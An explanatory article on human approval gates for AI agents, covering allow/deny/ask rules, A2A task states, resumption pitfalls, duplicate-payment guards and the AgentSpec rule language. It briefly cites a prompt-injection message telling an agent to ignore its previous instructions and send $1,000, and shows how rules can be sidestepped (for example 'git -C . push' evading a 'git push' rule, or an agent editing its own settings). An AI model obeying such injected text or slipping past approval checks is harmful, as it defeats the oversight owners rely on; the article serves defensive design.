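# Human approval gates for AI agents: how agent systems pause, ask and stop before acting

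## How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a point at which a proposed action waits until a person, or something standing in for a person, allows it. Banks and armed forces used such gates long before artificial intelligence. They are now common in AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions for software to carry out. An agent handling customer service for a shop can look up an order, change an address or refund a customer's card. An agent on a programmer's computer can delete files. With a gate, the owner can let an agent act alone where a mistake would do little harm and require approval where it could do a lot.

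### The agent loop

A language model produces text. It cannot send an email or move money by itself, and what makes it an agent is a loop that ordinary software runs around it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developers' guide from the company that makes the Claude models, breaks the loop into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. A tool is an operation the application can perform, such as a database query, with a name and a description of the inputs it needs.
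2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run one of those tools with particular inputs.
3. The application runs the operation.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call, usually because it has a final answer.

"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. A tool call is a small piece of data. In the weather lookup example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, it consists of the tool's name, an identifier for the call, and the inputs "San Francisco, CA" and "celsius". The application reads these fields and runs the code for the named tool. A request to refund $40 on order 17 has the same structure.

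Without limits, the loop can continue indefinitely and run up costs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, reports that production systems therefore cap the number of steps, the spending and the running time. These caps stop an agent whatever it is doing. An approval gate is more selective and sits between step 2 and step 3, when the application has the exact action but has not yet run it.

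### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent calls a lookup tool, learns that order 17 was a $40 lamp, and proposes a refund. The refund is still only a proposed tool call, and no money has moved. Without a gate, the application would pass the call straight to the payment system, and the customer would have the $40 before anyone at the shop knew.

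An approval gate pauses an agent's run until a reviewer decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. OpenAI's guide *Guardrails and human review* uses an order cancellation as an example. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it, and gives the application a list of pending actions and a saved copy of the run. The application collects a yes or no for each action, then restarts the run from the saved copy. Because a reviewer may take an hour or a weekend to answer, the application can store the saved copy and continue the same run when the answer arrives. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* applies the same process to agents that delegate work to other agents. If a helper agent proposes the cancellation, the pause still appears in the outermost run, where the application can put it to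 the reviewer.

If the shop's employee approves the refund, the payment code runs with order 17 and $40, the result goes back to the model, and the model tells the customer. If the employee refuses, the code doesn't run and the model receives the refusal instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the person can attach a comment to a refusal. The model receives the comment as the reason and keeps working, whereas in the main conversation a refusal without a comment ends the model's turn.

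The employee may also never answer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning the action does not run if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable. In the lamp example, the customer would have to wait longer. If the gate failed open instead, anyone could expect to get a refund by requesting it at night, when no one was available to review it.

An approval gate can also fail if the action changes after the check. An approval for $40 should not carry over to $400. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent tool in which some add-on programs can rewrite a call's inputs before it runs. If one does, the tool evaluates its rules again, and an earlier approval cannot satisfy a new demand for confirmation. This is a pending-action guard, a check that stops a waiting action from running early, running twice, or running in a form nobody approved.

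### Allow, deny, ask

If a shop sent every tool call to an employee, the employee would have to approve even the lookup of order 17. So software usually checks each call first and gives one of three verdicts. "Allow" runs the call at once, "deny" blocks it, and "ask" holds it for a person. In the standard arrangement, which Huang and Zhou (2026) describe in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, the software checks each call against its deny rules, then its allow rules, and sends any call that matches neither to a human.

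The order of the checks matters because two rules can match the same call. Suppose the shop has one rule allowing any refund under $100 and another requiring a person's approval if the money would go to a different card from the one the customer paid with. A $40 refund to a new card matches both. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, so an employee would see the refund. Docker checks deny, then allow, then ask, so the $40 would go out without anyone seeing it. Neither order is wrong, but someone who moved these rules from Claude Code to Docker without noticing the difference would lose a gate. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule wherever confirmation is necessary.

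In Claude Code, a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule, though people tend to expect the reverse. A rule that denies every command to Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless command for listing files there, even if another rule specifically allows that command. Nobody can make an exception to a ban without rewriting it, but an administrator can rely on the ban without checking everyone else's allow rules. Anthropic applies the same principle to hooks, which are small programs that a developer can attach to run before the rules. A hook can deny a call, but its "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules.

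When no rule mentions a call, Docker's response depends on which of four modes is in use and whether the software has labelled the call safe, destructive or unknown. "Strict" mode asks about every such call. "Balanced" runs the safe calls and asks about the rest, "restricted" runs the safe calls and refuses the rest, and "autonomous" runs them all. Restricted mode is for agents running when nobody is available to answer questions.

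### In the prompt, in training or in code

The reliability of a rule such as "ask before refunding more than $100" depends a good deal on whether it is written in the prompt, trained into the model, or implemented in code outside the model.

The prompt is the written instruction that the model receives along with the user's message. Anyone can write one, and it can include rules that are hard to program, such as "check with a colleague if the customer seems confused about which order they mean". But the model receives the rule as text among other text and may fail to follow it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* treats agents that "fail to follow complicated instructions" as an ordinary engineering problem, though it doesn't say how often this happens. Other text can also conflict with the rule, as in the guide's example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its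 previous instructions and send $1,000 to the customer's account.

Training can give the model itself a general disposition to ask before acting. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says the model should work out which actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as deleting all the files when a user asks for a tidy desktop. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that in agent work the model should fill in details by itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. These two demands are in tension, since a model that asked about every detail would be useless as an agent, so the model has to judge each time whether to ask. A trained disposition is present in every application that uses the model, including those whose developers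 never thought about approval. However, it does not include the shop's $100 limit, and the shop has no way to be sure the disposition will hold on the next call.

In code, the rule compares the proposed refund with the limit. A customer may convince the model that a $1,000 refund is due, but the software still holds the refund for approval. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, written instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. Zhou and colleagues describe a wider shift from writing rules in prompts to putting them in enforced settings, some of which organisations set so that individual projects cannot override them.

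Code checks only what somebody wrote it to check. A Claude Code rule against commands beginning "git push", which publish a programmer's work, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. A code sample in OpenAI's *Human in the loop* requires approval when a subject line contains the word "refund", so "your money back" would pass without approval. A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total, so an agent could still issue twelve refunds of $90. Huang and Zhou discuss this last problem, in which actions are safe one at a time but dangerous together. They propose containment through budget caps, network restrictions and a sandbox, which is a closed-off part of the computer that the agent's programs cannot reach out of. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, Claude Code uses permission rules to determine when the agent asks for approval and a sandbox to limit what its programs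 can access.

The model must also be unable to edit the rules on its own. An agent that edits files could otherwise change the file that contains them. Claude Code protects its settings folder by normally prompting the user before the agent writes there. One mode removes all prompts, including this one, and Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage.

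A rule with a number in it is clearly better enforced in code. But nobody has a reliable way to program "ask when the request is ambiguous", so that rule has to rely on the prompt and the model's training.

### Grounds for asking

Which actions deserve a person's time? Huang and Zhou sort them by reversibility (can anyone undo it?) and impact (how much damage if it is wrong?). OpenAI suggests giving each tool a rating of low, medium or high on similar grounds, including whether it only reads data or also changes it, and how much money is at stake. For the shop the sorting might come out like this:

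| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 17 | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Allow |
| Change a delivery address before dispatch | Yes | Small | Allow |
| Refund $40 | Not easily | $40 | Allow |
| Refund $4,000 | Not easily | $4,000 | Ask |
| Erase the customer database | Only from a backup | Possibly the business | Deny |

The two refunds use the same tool, so a rating for each tool is too coarse, and the rule has to depend on the inputs. The same is true of computer commands such as "find", which harmlessly searches for files until someone adds "-delete". In its standard mode, Claude Code prompts for the deleting form even where a broad rule allows "find". Reversibility also depends on the surroundings, since deleting a file matters little on a machine with last night's backup. Huang and Zhou warn that sorting can also become too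 fine, making the rules a burden to maintain.

OpenAI recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Such a gate is partly a trial period, which the shop ended when it went from approving every refund to approving only those of $100 or more.

### The person at the gate

Approval gates for agents draw on much older ideas about how people should supervise dangerous or automatic systems. The oldest is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people for a critical action. Minuteman missile crews keep their launch codes in a safe with two locks, and each of the two officers can open only one. They must also turn two launch keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Many banks use a similar rule for their vaults. US Air Force policy also requires that each person be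 able to recognise an incorrect procedure by the other. An employee who approves refunds without being able to see the order adds little protection, because they can't tell whether a refund is a mistake.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of busy people to stop responding to warnings that come too often. Before a fatal train collision in Washington in 2009, the control system was producing about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits, which investigators concluded would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. Users of AI agents can develop a similar approval fatigue, which Huang and Zhou describe as clicking "approve" by reflex. An allow rule for harmless actions can therefore improve safety as well as convenience, because it saves the reviewer's attention for the calls that need it.

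Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, even when that evidence is correct. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not follow such an alert. A refund proposed by an agent is also a machine's suggestion, and it comes with the model's reasons for it.

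*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why people struggle to supervise automatic systems, is about industrial plants and flight decks. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An approval gate avoids this problem because it calls the person when there is something to decide, but the other problems still apply. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Checking takes skill, which operators lose when they no longer do the job themselves. Making them keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and the same is surely true of pressing a "Yes" button.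 *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of reported cases, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

This applies to some actions more than others. The employee can check a $40 refund against the order in a few seconds and probably knows the shop's policy better than the model does. A programmer who has to approve a long database command that the model wrote in a moment is much closer to the position of Bainbridge's operator.

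### Stages, pauses, endings and overrides

A gate on a single tool call is the simplest case. Longer tasks need a few more terms.

A user-gated stage is a workflow step that the agent cannot enter or leave until the user agrees. For example, a shop might divide a return into "establish what happened", "propose a remedy" and "pay", and keep the agent out of the payment stage until the customer has accepted the remedy. The approver in this case is the customer, who knows what they want but may know nothing about the shop's rules.

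A pause condition is a stated circumstance in which the agent must stop and wait. An obvious example is an amount over a limit, but the condition doesn't have to concern an action. For example, OpenAI recommends that the agent hand over to a person when it has tried several times and still cannot understand what the customer wants.

A task in a terminal state has ended and cannot resume. If the customer withdraws the claim for the lamp, the task ends, and if they change their mind later, they need a new task with a new approval. A refund waiting for an employee is in an interrupted state and can continue from where it stopped.

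An override rule sets who may lift a block or a pause, for which actions and for how long. The duration can vary within one product. In Claude Code, answering "don't ask again" for a typed command applies to all later sessions in the same project, while a standing approval for file edits ends with the session. A block that the user cannot override is called a hard deny. At the University of Vermont, for example, staff and students who use Claude Code cannot re-allow anything the university's administrators have denied.

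## How a paused task is held, approved and ended: the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a standard that lets one AI agent hand work to another, including one at another company. It defines fixed names for a task's interrupted and terminal states, so software on both sides can distinguish a task that is waiting, such as a refund, from one that has ended. Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*).

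In A2A, the client is the agent that requests work and the server is the agent that does it. Suppose the shop's customer-service agent passes refunds to its payment company's agent. The shop's agent reads the payment agent's Agent Card, a published description of what it can do, and sends it a message asking for a refund of $40 on order 17. The payment agent replies with a task, which has an identifier and a state. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The shop receives the card, the task identifier and the task's states, but has no access to the payment agent's tools, memory or plans. It can therefore see that a task is waiting, but not the tool call that caused the wait.

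### The eight states

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference guide to the protocol's data types, defines eight task states, plus a placeholder for an unknown state. A task is "submitted" once the server has acknowledged it and "working" while the agent processes it. "Input required" and "authorization required" are interrupted states, and "completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" are terminal states. The table lists the moves between states that A2A's rules describe.

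| From | To | What causes the move |
|---|---|---|
| No task yet | Submitted | The server acknowledges the client's request |
| Submitted | Working | The agent starts on the task |
| Working | Input required | The agent needs more information |
| Input required | Working | The client replies with a message that carries the task's identifier |
| Working | Authorization required | The agent needs a credential or an approval |
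| Authorization required | Working | The agent receives the credential or approval |
| Working | Completed | The agent finishes successfully |
| Working | Failed | The task ends with an error |
| No task yet, or any state that is not terminal | Rejected | The agent decides not to do the task |
| Any state that is not terminal | Canceled | The client asks to cancel and the server succeeds in doing so |
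| Any terminal state | None | The server answers further messages with an error |

"Rejected" means that the agent has declined the task, either at the start or after looking into it, not that a person has refused an approval. If the shop's employee refuses the refund, the client can send that refusal to the waiting task, and the payment agent then decides what to do. It might offer store credit or end the task. The number of rejected tasks therefore doesn't measure how often employees refuse refunds.

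Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, canceling a task is only a request. The server tries to cancel the task but doesn't guarantee success, since the task may have already finished or reached a stage where the server can't stop it. So a customer who withdraws a claim could still receive the $40.

### A question or a request for approval?

In the specification's example of input required, a user asks for a flight and the agent asks where the user wants to fly from and to. Its two examples of authorization required are an agent that needs an access token for another service and an agent that needs "human approval before a destructive action is taken". So the protocol has a separate state for approvals, and a well-designed payment agent would use it to ask about the $40.

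The separation is loose, though. Input required covers any additional input from the user, including "yes, go ahead", so a developer could use it for approvals and stay within its definition. Authorization required covers both an expired login and a manager's consent, but Google Cloud's one-line definition mentions only authentication, which normally means proving who you are. The agent usually has to attach a message explaining what it needs, but the message can be ordinary text.

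This matters if the client is itself an agent. To save the customer time, the shop might let its agent answer simple questions from the payment agent without involving a person. If the payment agent asked for approval under input required, the shop's agent might approve the refund on its own. The two companies would need to agree beforehand on which state to use for approval requests, or add a structured label through an extension, A2A's mechanism for attaching extra data.

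### Reporting a pause and enforcing one

A2A lets an agent report that it is waiting for approval, but does not make it wait. Servers must check that a caller has the right to view or cancel a task, but the agent's developer decides which actions need a person's approval. The A2A specification describes the "authorization required" state as a fallback, because an agent may have other ways to get approval, such as messaging a person directly. A payment agent that never paused could still follow the rules for interrupted states, and the shop using it would learn only that the task was complete.

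AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), which appeared five months after version 1.0.0 of the protocol, quotes a passage from the specification's working draft that states this limit. A2A does not define what an approval covers, its form, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. An agent must not treat a task's move into the authorization-required state as permission to do anything. It also may not assume that a credential obtained in that state covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for that.

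A worked example from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and permission software for agents, shows how a tool server could enforce approval. The A2A task states only carry the request to someone who can answer it. In the example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why a checkout page is slow and to fix it if that is safe. The agent delegates the job to a specialist agent, which reads the logs and tries to restart a payment service. The server that holds the restart tool blocks the call because a rule marks the tool "Needs Approval". The specialist's task moves to authorization required, the first agent moves its own task to the same state, and the engineer receives the request along with the goal they originally set.

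AGNTCY says that parts of this example do not exist yet. No standard connects the tool server's rule to the A2A state, and no standard approval object ties the engineer's "yes" to one task and one action. An A2A message also has no field for naming the operation. The receiving agent has to infer "restart" or "refund" from the text, so a policy engine between two agents has no operation name to check against its rules. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out gaps that its own software would fill, but Google Cloud's list of what a message contains confirms that the field is missing.

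### Saving the task

The protocol leaves the pause to the developer, who therefore has to make sure the task still exists when the answer comes. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that the default task store keeps tasks in memory, which suits a demonstration but not a service with real customers. If the server restarted on Saturday night, a refund that an employee was going to approve on Monday would be lost. Storing tasks in a database prevents this, but the addresses to which the server sends updates must be stored in a database too, or the server won't be able to send updates about the task after a restart. Version 1.0 also lets a client list its tasks by state, so a shop that has lost its task identifiers can still find every refund awaiting authorization.

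*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes how AgentRunner, a framework that runs agents for businesses with many branches, saves paused tasks. When AgentRunner's software gives a tool call a high enough risk score, it stops the call and puts the task into a state called pending_approval until a person confirms. This state is saved in a checkpoint, from which the software rebuilds the task after a restart.

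In a test on 537 real business tasks, Pan and Hou report a 0.5% rate of high-risk operations going ahead without review, against 12.8% for a single agent with no such controls. The difference reflects the whole framework, including a second model that reviews the first one's plans. The test did not measure how well pending tasks survive restarts. The stored pause protects only the calls that the risk score catches.

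A program may change while a task it saved is waiting for approval. If the shop switches its refund tool from dollars to cents over the weekend, a saved call for "40" would refund 40 cents instead of $40. For approvals that may take a while, OpenAI recommends saving a version marker with the run so that the application can load the run with the matching code.

### Showing the action

The approver needs to see what will run rather than a model's summary of it, since a summary can leave out the one detail that is wrong. OpenAI's software gives the application the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. Its sample program shows the tool and arguments to the user and treats any answer other than "y" or "yes" as a refusal.

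The guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also recommends showing every argument. Its sample code, however, sets the amount of each expense in the list of pending approvals to 0, with a comment that the real amount would come from elsewhere. The sample screen prints that number as the heading of each request, so a developer who copied the code unchanged would ask people to approve "$0", although the description underneath would give the correct amount.

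### Resuming, and the code that runs twice

A program in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, consists of nodes, which are steps containing code. A developer pauses a node by calling a function named interrupt. The framework then saves the program's state and waits. When approval arrives, according to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the framework runs the entire node again from its first line instead of continuing from the line where it stopped.

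A node might email the customer to say the shop is looking into the refund, pause for approval, and then pay. After the employee approves, the node starts again from the top and sends a second email. If the developer had put the payment before the pause, the node would pay the customer twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a node of their own, or to make them idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. In a thread on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer whose code was supposed to run exactly once per pause asked for a supported way to detect a resumption. The alternative was to split each node in two, which the developer called "ceremony forced by the runtime".

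LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order. If a node pauses for a question about a refund and then for one about a voucher, the first saved answer goes to whichever question comes first when the node reruns. If the rerun skips the refund question, LangGraph could apply the employee's "yes" for the refund to the voucher. LangChain therefore tells developers to keep the questions in the same order on every run. It also warns against wrapping the pause in a general error handler, because LangGraph pauses by raising a special error, and a handler that catches all errors would stop that error from reaching the framework.

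In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools. When the program reaches a call that needs approval, the software records the tool and its arguments and abandons the run. After approval, it runs the program again from the beginning but reads the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them, so the customer in the example would get one email. OpenAI's software checks for approval before the tool's code starts and resumes the run where it left off, so none of the tool's code runs twice.

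Even if an agent pauses reliably, the pending action can still go wrong in several ways. Four conditions cover the main failures, and a developer can test each condition by causing that failure on purpose.

### Nothing runs without an approval for its exact arguments

An employee might approve a $40 refund on order 17, and the amount might then change to $400, perhaps because the model proposed the refund again after another message from the customer. If the software recorded only that someone approved a refund on order 17, the customer gets $400.

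*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a safeguard for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The gateway, the software between the agent and its tools, binds each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. In the shop, the gateway would hash the $40 refund when the employee approves it and again just before payment. The $400 refund would produce a different hash, so the approval would not apply to it. The approver would also see a dry-run diff, a preview of what the action would change. The paper argues for the design but reports no measurements.

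The two hashes must be computed from data in the same format. If a program wrote the order number before the amount one time and after it the next, a valid call would fail the check. A2A already prevents this problem for signed Agent Cards by requiring software to put the fields in a fixed order and remove unnecessary spaces before the card is signed. A gateway could do the same with tool calls.

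A hash also detects changes only to the arguments themselves. If the call sends the refund to "the customer's default card" and someone changes the default on Sunday, the hash still matches on Monday, but the money goes to a different card. The call should identify the specific card.

OpenAI's software ties an approval to the identifier of one call. Developers can also choose to approve future calls automatically, but this removes the protection, because the employee who approved $40 has not seen the next amount. LangChain lets a reviewer edit a call before it runs, which is fine as long as the reviewer approves the edited version. If a separate system handles approvals, LangChain advises submitting any changed request as a new one.

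The test is simple: approve a call, change one argument and try to run it. The software should refuse.

### Each approval works once and then expires

Suppose the employee approves the $40 refund and the payment system pays it, but the shop's server crashes before recording the payment. After the restart, the saved state still shows the refund as approved but unpaid, so the software pays it again. The hash doesn't prevent this because the arguments are the same both times.

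Approvals also expire in Podala Narasimha's design, but a second payment might come only a minute after the first, before the approval has expired. The software therefore has to mark each approval as used. If it does this before paying, a crash between the two steps leaves the customer without a refund, but if it pays first, a crash at that point can lead to two refunds.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with every attempt at the same payment. The payment system stores the key and ignores repeats. Pan and Hou include such a check in AgentRunner to stop retries from making the same change twice. The key must come from the saved state, because if the code generated a new random key on each run, the payment system would process a retry as a new payment.

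Some outside systems don't accept such keys, and Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a more cautious method for them. The software marks a call as "executing" before making it and as "applied" after recording the result. If the computer stops partway through, the run can remain unfinished until a later cleanup marks it as an error, and approving it does not restart it. This prevents an automatic second payment, but somebody has to check whether the first one went through.

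The shop may also lose its connection after sending an approval and not know whether the approval arrived. Sending it again could count as a second approval. A2A lets agents use message identifiers to detect duplicates but does not require them to. Ghumare notes that A2A's automatic notifications can also arrive more than once. To test the protection against duplicates, a developer can deliver the same approval twice, then repeat the test with a crash immediately after the payment, and count the refunds each time.

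### No task leaves a terminal state

On Friday the payment agent asks for approval of the refund. On Saturday the customer finds that the lamp only had a loose bulb and withdraws the claim, so the shop cancels the task. On Monday the employee opens Friday's email and clicks "approve".

If an approval for a canceled task arrives as an A2A message, the server has to refuse it, because a canceled task accepts no further messages. However, the specification normally has credentials reach the agent through a separate channel, so that other agents in the chain cannot read them. The agent may then continue as soon as it has the credential, without a message from the client. The rule about messages does not cover an approval that arrives this way, so the agent's own code has to check that the task is still open.

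The software must check a task's state and change it in a single step. Otherwise, if a cancellation and an approval arrived at the same moment, two parts of the program could both find the task waiting and act on it. A database can prevent this by accepting the approval only if the task is still waiting at the instant of the change. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had a weaker safeguard, according to its developer documentation. It kept approvals in the memory of individual processes (running programs), and the first answer to a request was final only within one process, so two processes could accept different answers to the same request.

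If the customer changes their mind again, A2A lets the new task share context with the old one, so the customer would not have to explain about the lamp a second time. A test of this guard should cancel a waiting task, then send the approval by every route the system supports.

### No conflicting action starts while one is pending

Suppose instead that the customer keeps the claim open and the refund request waits over the weekend. On Sunday another employee, who has not seen the request, sends a replacement lamp. On Monday the first employee approves the refund. It goes through because the arguments match, the approval is new and the task is still open, so the customer gets both a new lamp and $40.

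The strictest solution is to lock order 17 so that the software can't start any other remedy while the refund is pending. A lock is easy to understand and test, but if nobody answers the request, the order stays locked.

The software can instead allow other actions and check for changes before it pays. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause. Pan and Hou outline a more systematic method, in which each request records which version of the data it is based on. If two agents try to make conflicting changes, the later one gets an error and joins a queue to try again. They had put only part of this design into production.

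Software can reasonably retry routine updates automatically, but not an approved refund. The employee approved the $40 when the customer had no working lamp, so if the order has changed since then, the software should show the employee the new facts and ask again. A gateway that previews each action, as Podala Narasimha proposes, could repeat the preview after approval and stop if the result is different. All of these checks depend on shared records, so they can't detect the conflict if the second employee sends the lamp without updating order 17.

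### When nobody answers

Systems differ a good deal in how long they wait and what they do afterwards.

| System | How long a request waits | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | The protocol sets no limit | The agent's developer decides |
| LangGraph | Indefinitely | Nothing happens until someone answers |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | As long as the application keeps the saved run | The application's developer decides |
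| AgentRunner | Until a person confirms | Nothing happens until then |
| Cloudflare Workflows | Up to the developer's limit, which is seven days in the sample | The developer's code passes the request to someone else or rejects it |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | Until an expiry time in the settings | The request expires |

While a request waits indefinitely, the action does not run, but the customer gets no answer, any lock stays in place, and the facts behind the request become less reliable each day. A time limit ends the request, provided that silence counts as a refusal. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours, which gives the shop a chance to respond before the limit.

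Developers also need to test the time limit. Cloudflare's sample for handling timeouts stops with an error if the approval is empty. The guide's basic sample has the same seven-day limit but processes the expense without that check. If a timeout does return an empty approval, as the timeout sample assumes, the basic sample would process an unapproved expense after seven days.

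## Writing approval rules in code: AgentSpec

The guards above protect an action that the software is already holding. Someone also has to decide which actions it should hold, and write that decision precisely enough for a program to apply. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language, also called AgentSpec, for writing rules that constrain agents. A rule takes about five lines, and people who didn't write it can still read it.

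### A rule for a bank transfer

In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and receives money regularly, so a confirmation every time would be a nuisance. But the user may also have a friend or a new employee named Bob. This rule covers both situations:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
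end
```

The first line names the rule and the last line ends it. The "trigger" line makes the software evaluate the rule whenever the agent is about to make a transfer to anyone. The "check" line contains a condition that is true when the recipient is not a family member, since the exclamation mark means "not". The "enforce" line sets what happens if the condition is true.

For a transfer to the son, the trigger matches but the condition is false, so the software skips the "enforce" line and sends the $100 without asking the user. For a transfer to a stranger, the condition is true, so the software holds the transfer and asks the user whether to proceed. The transfer runs if the user says yes, and the task ends if the user says no.

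A rule can have several conditions, and it applies only if all of them are true. Holding transfers that are to a stranger or over $1,000 therefore requires two rules. If no rule applies to an action, the action runs.

The five lines leave out the hardest part, which is writing "is_to_family_member" in an ordinary programming language. It is a predicate, a function that returns true or false. If it only compared first names with a list of relatives, the agent could send $100 to a Bob who isn't a relative without asking for approval. Comparing account numbers would be safer.

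### Four ways to intervene

AgentSpec can consult a rule before an action, after a change in the agent's surroundings, or when the agent declares its task finished. The author then chooses among four enforcements:

- **User inspection** asks a person whether to proceed.
- **Self-examination** tells the model which rule it was about to break and has it plan a different action.
- **A substitute action** runs something the author chose in advance, such as slowing a car down.
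- **Stop** ends the task.

Only user inspection is an approval gate. Stop blocks the action outright and ends the task. Self-examination leaves the decision with the model that proposed the action, and Wang and colleagues report no results for this option.

### Checking an action against the run so far

Wang and colleagues describe an agent's run as a sequence of states and actions. The agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀, arrives in s₁, and so on. At step i, the model receives the user's instruction u and the current state, and proposes an action aᵢ. Before the software carries out the action, each predicate p receives u and the run so far, τᵢ, and returns true or false. The agent has violated a rule if p(u, τᵢ) is true for every predicate p in that rule. The enforcement then changes the next step, for example by replacing aᵢ with the action that ends the task.

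A predicate can use data from the whole run, so it could add up earlier refunds and detect an agent that issues twelve $90 refunds to one customer. But if twelve customers each started a separate run, every run would contain only one refund, and the predicate would need the shop's own records to calculate the total.

AgentSpec also has no words for "before", "after" or "total". A rule's author can program these ideas inside a predicate, but readers of the rule see only the predicate's name. Several newer languages express order in the rule itself, and some systems apply such rules to whole customer-service workflows. *VIGIL* (2026) adds conditions on order and history to the form of an ordinary access rule. In an airline example from *Soteria* (2026), every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that looked up the same reservation. A shop could use the same pattern to stop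 an agent from refunding a purchase it had never looked up. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that applies rules about order while the model is still generating its next call, and reports that agents using the system never broke the rules in tests.

Some requirements specify what an agent must do after an action. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must email all attendees immediately after changing a calendar event. The change itself doesn't violate the requirement, so the software has to record that the emails are due and block other actions until they are sent.

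Most rules are simpler than this. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the policies for three kinds of agent, which handled customer service, car controls and medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements. Only five of the 93 needed rules about order or where information may flow, and all five came from the medical policy, which a language model had written for the study.

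### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Test cases | Without the rules | With the rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky instructions from RedCode-Exec | The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases | The rules flagged 333 of the 422 | User inspection |
| Household robot | 250 hazardous tasks from SafeAgentBench | The robot completed up to 79% of them, depending on the hazard | 0% for every hazard | Stop |
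| Self-driving car | 8 scenarios from FixDrive | The car broke a traffic law, crashed or got stuck | The car complied every time | Preset driving actions |

The paper's headline result for code is that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs, or 79%. But in two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's 58 programs did not contain the bug the instruction had asked for, so there was nothing to catch. Without those 58, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Most of the misses were in one category, programs that leak secrets indirectly through side channels.

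The researchers themselves then decided whether each flagged program could run. They analysed what each program would do and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless. In the category for unsafe loading of stored data, they approved all 24 programs that the rules had flagged. No one outside the research team approved or refused an action in any of the three tests, and the robot and car tests included no approval requests. The researchers knew that every instruction in the collection was meant to be risky, so they had more reason to look closely than a shop employee who mostly sees legitimate refunds. The experiments therefore measure how well the rules pick out dangerous actions, but give little evidence of how well an ordinary user would judge approval requests.

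Twelve rules covered all 250 robot tasks, and a single rule about pouring prevented 96 hazards. It lets the robot pour only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but cannot pour water on a laptop. With the rules in place, the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell slightly, from 59% to 54%.

Wang and colleagues took the driving rules from FixDrive, which also supplied the scenarios. One rule sets a longer following distance when another vehicle is within ten metres. A preset action makes sense here because a car about to hit something can't wait for approval. But there were only eight scenarios, and the rules were made for them, so the perfect score mainly shows that AgentSpec can express and apply such rules. It is weak evidence about how a car would behave on other roads.

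AgentSpec added very little computing time. Reading the rules took 1.4 milliseconds and evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run lasted 25 seconds for the code agent and 10 seconds for the robot. These figures leave out the time a person takes to answer, which is nearly all of the delay at an approval gate.

### The same rules on other runs

Precision and recall are useful measures for judging such rules. Precision is the share of flagged actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules flagged. A rule that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and its users will soon have approval fatigue.

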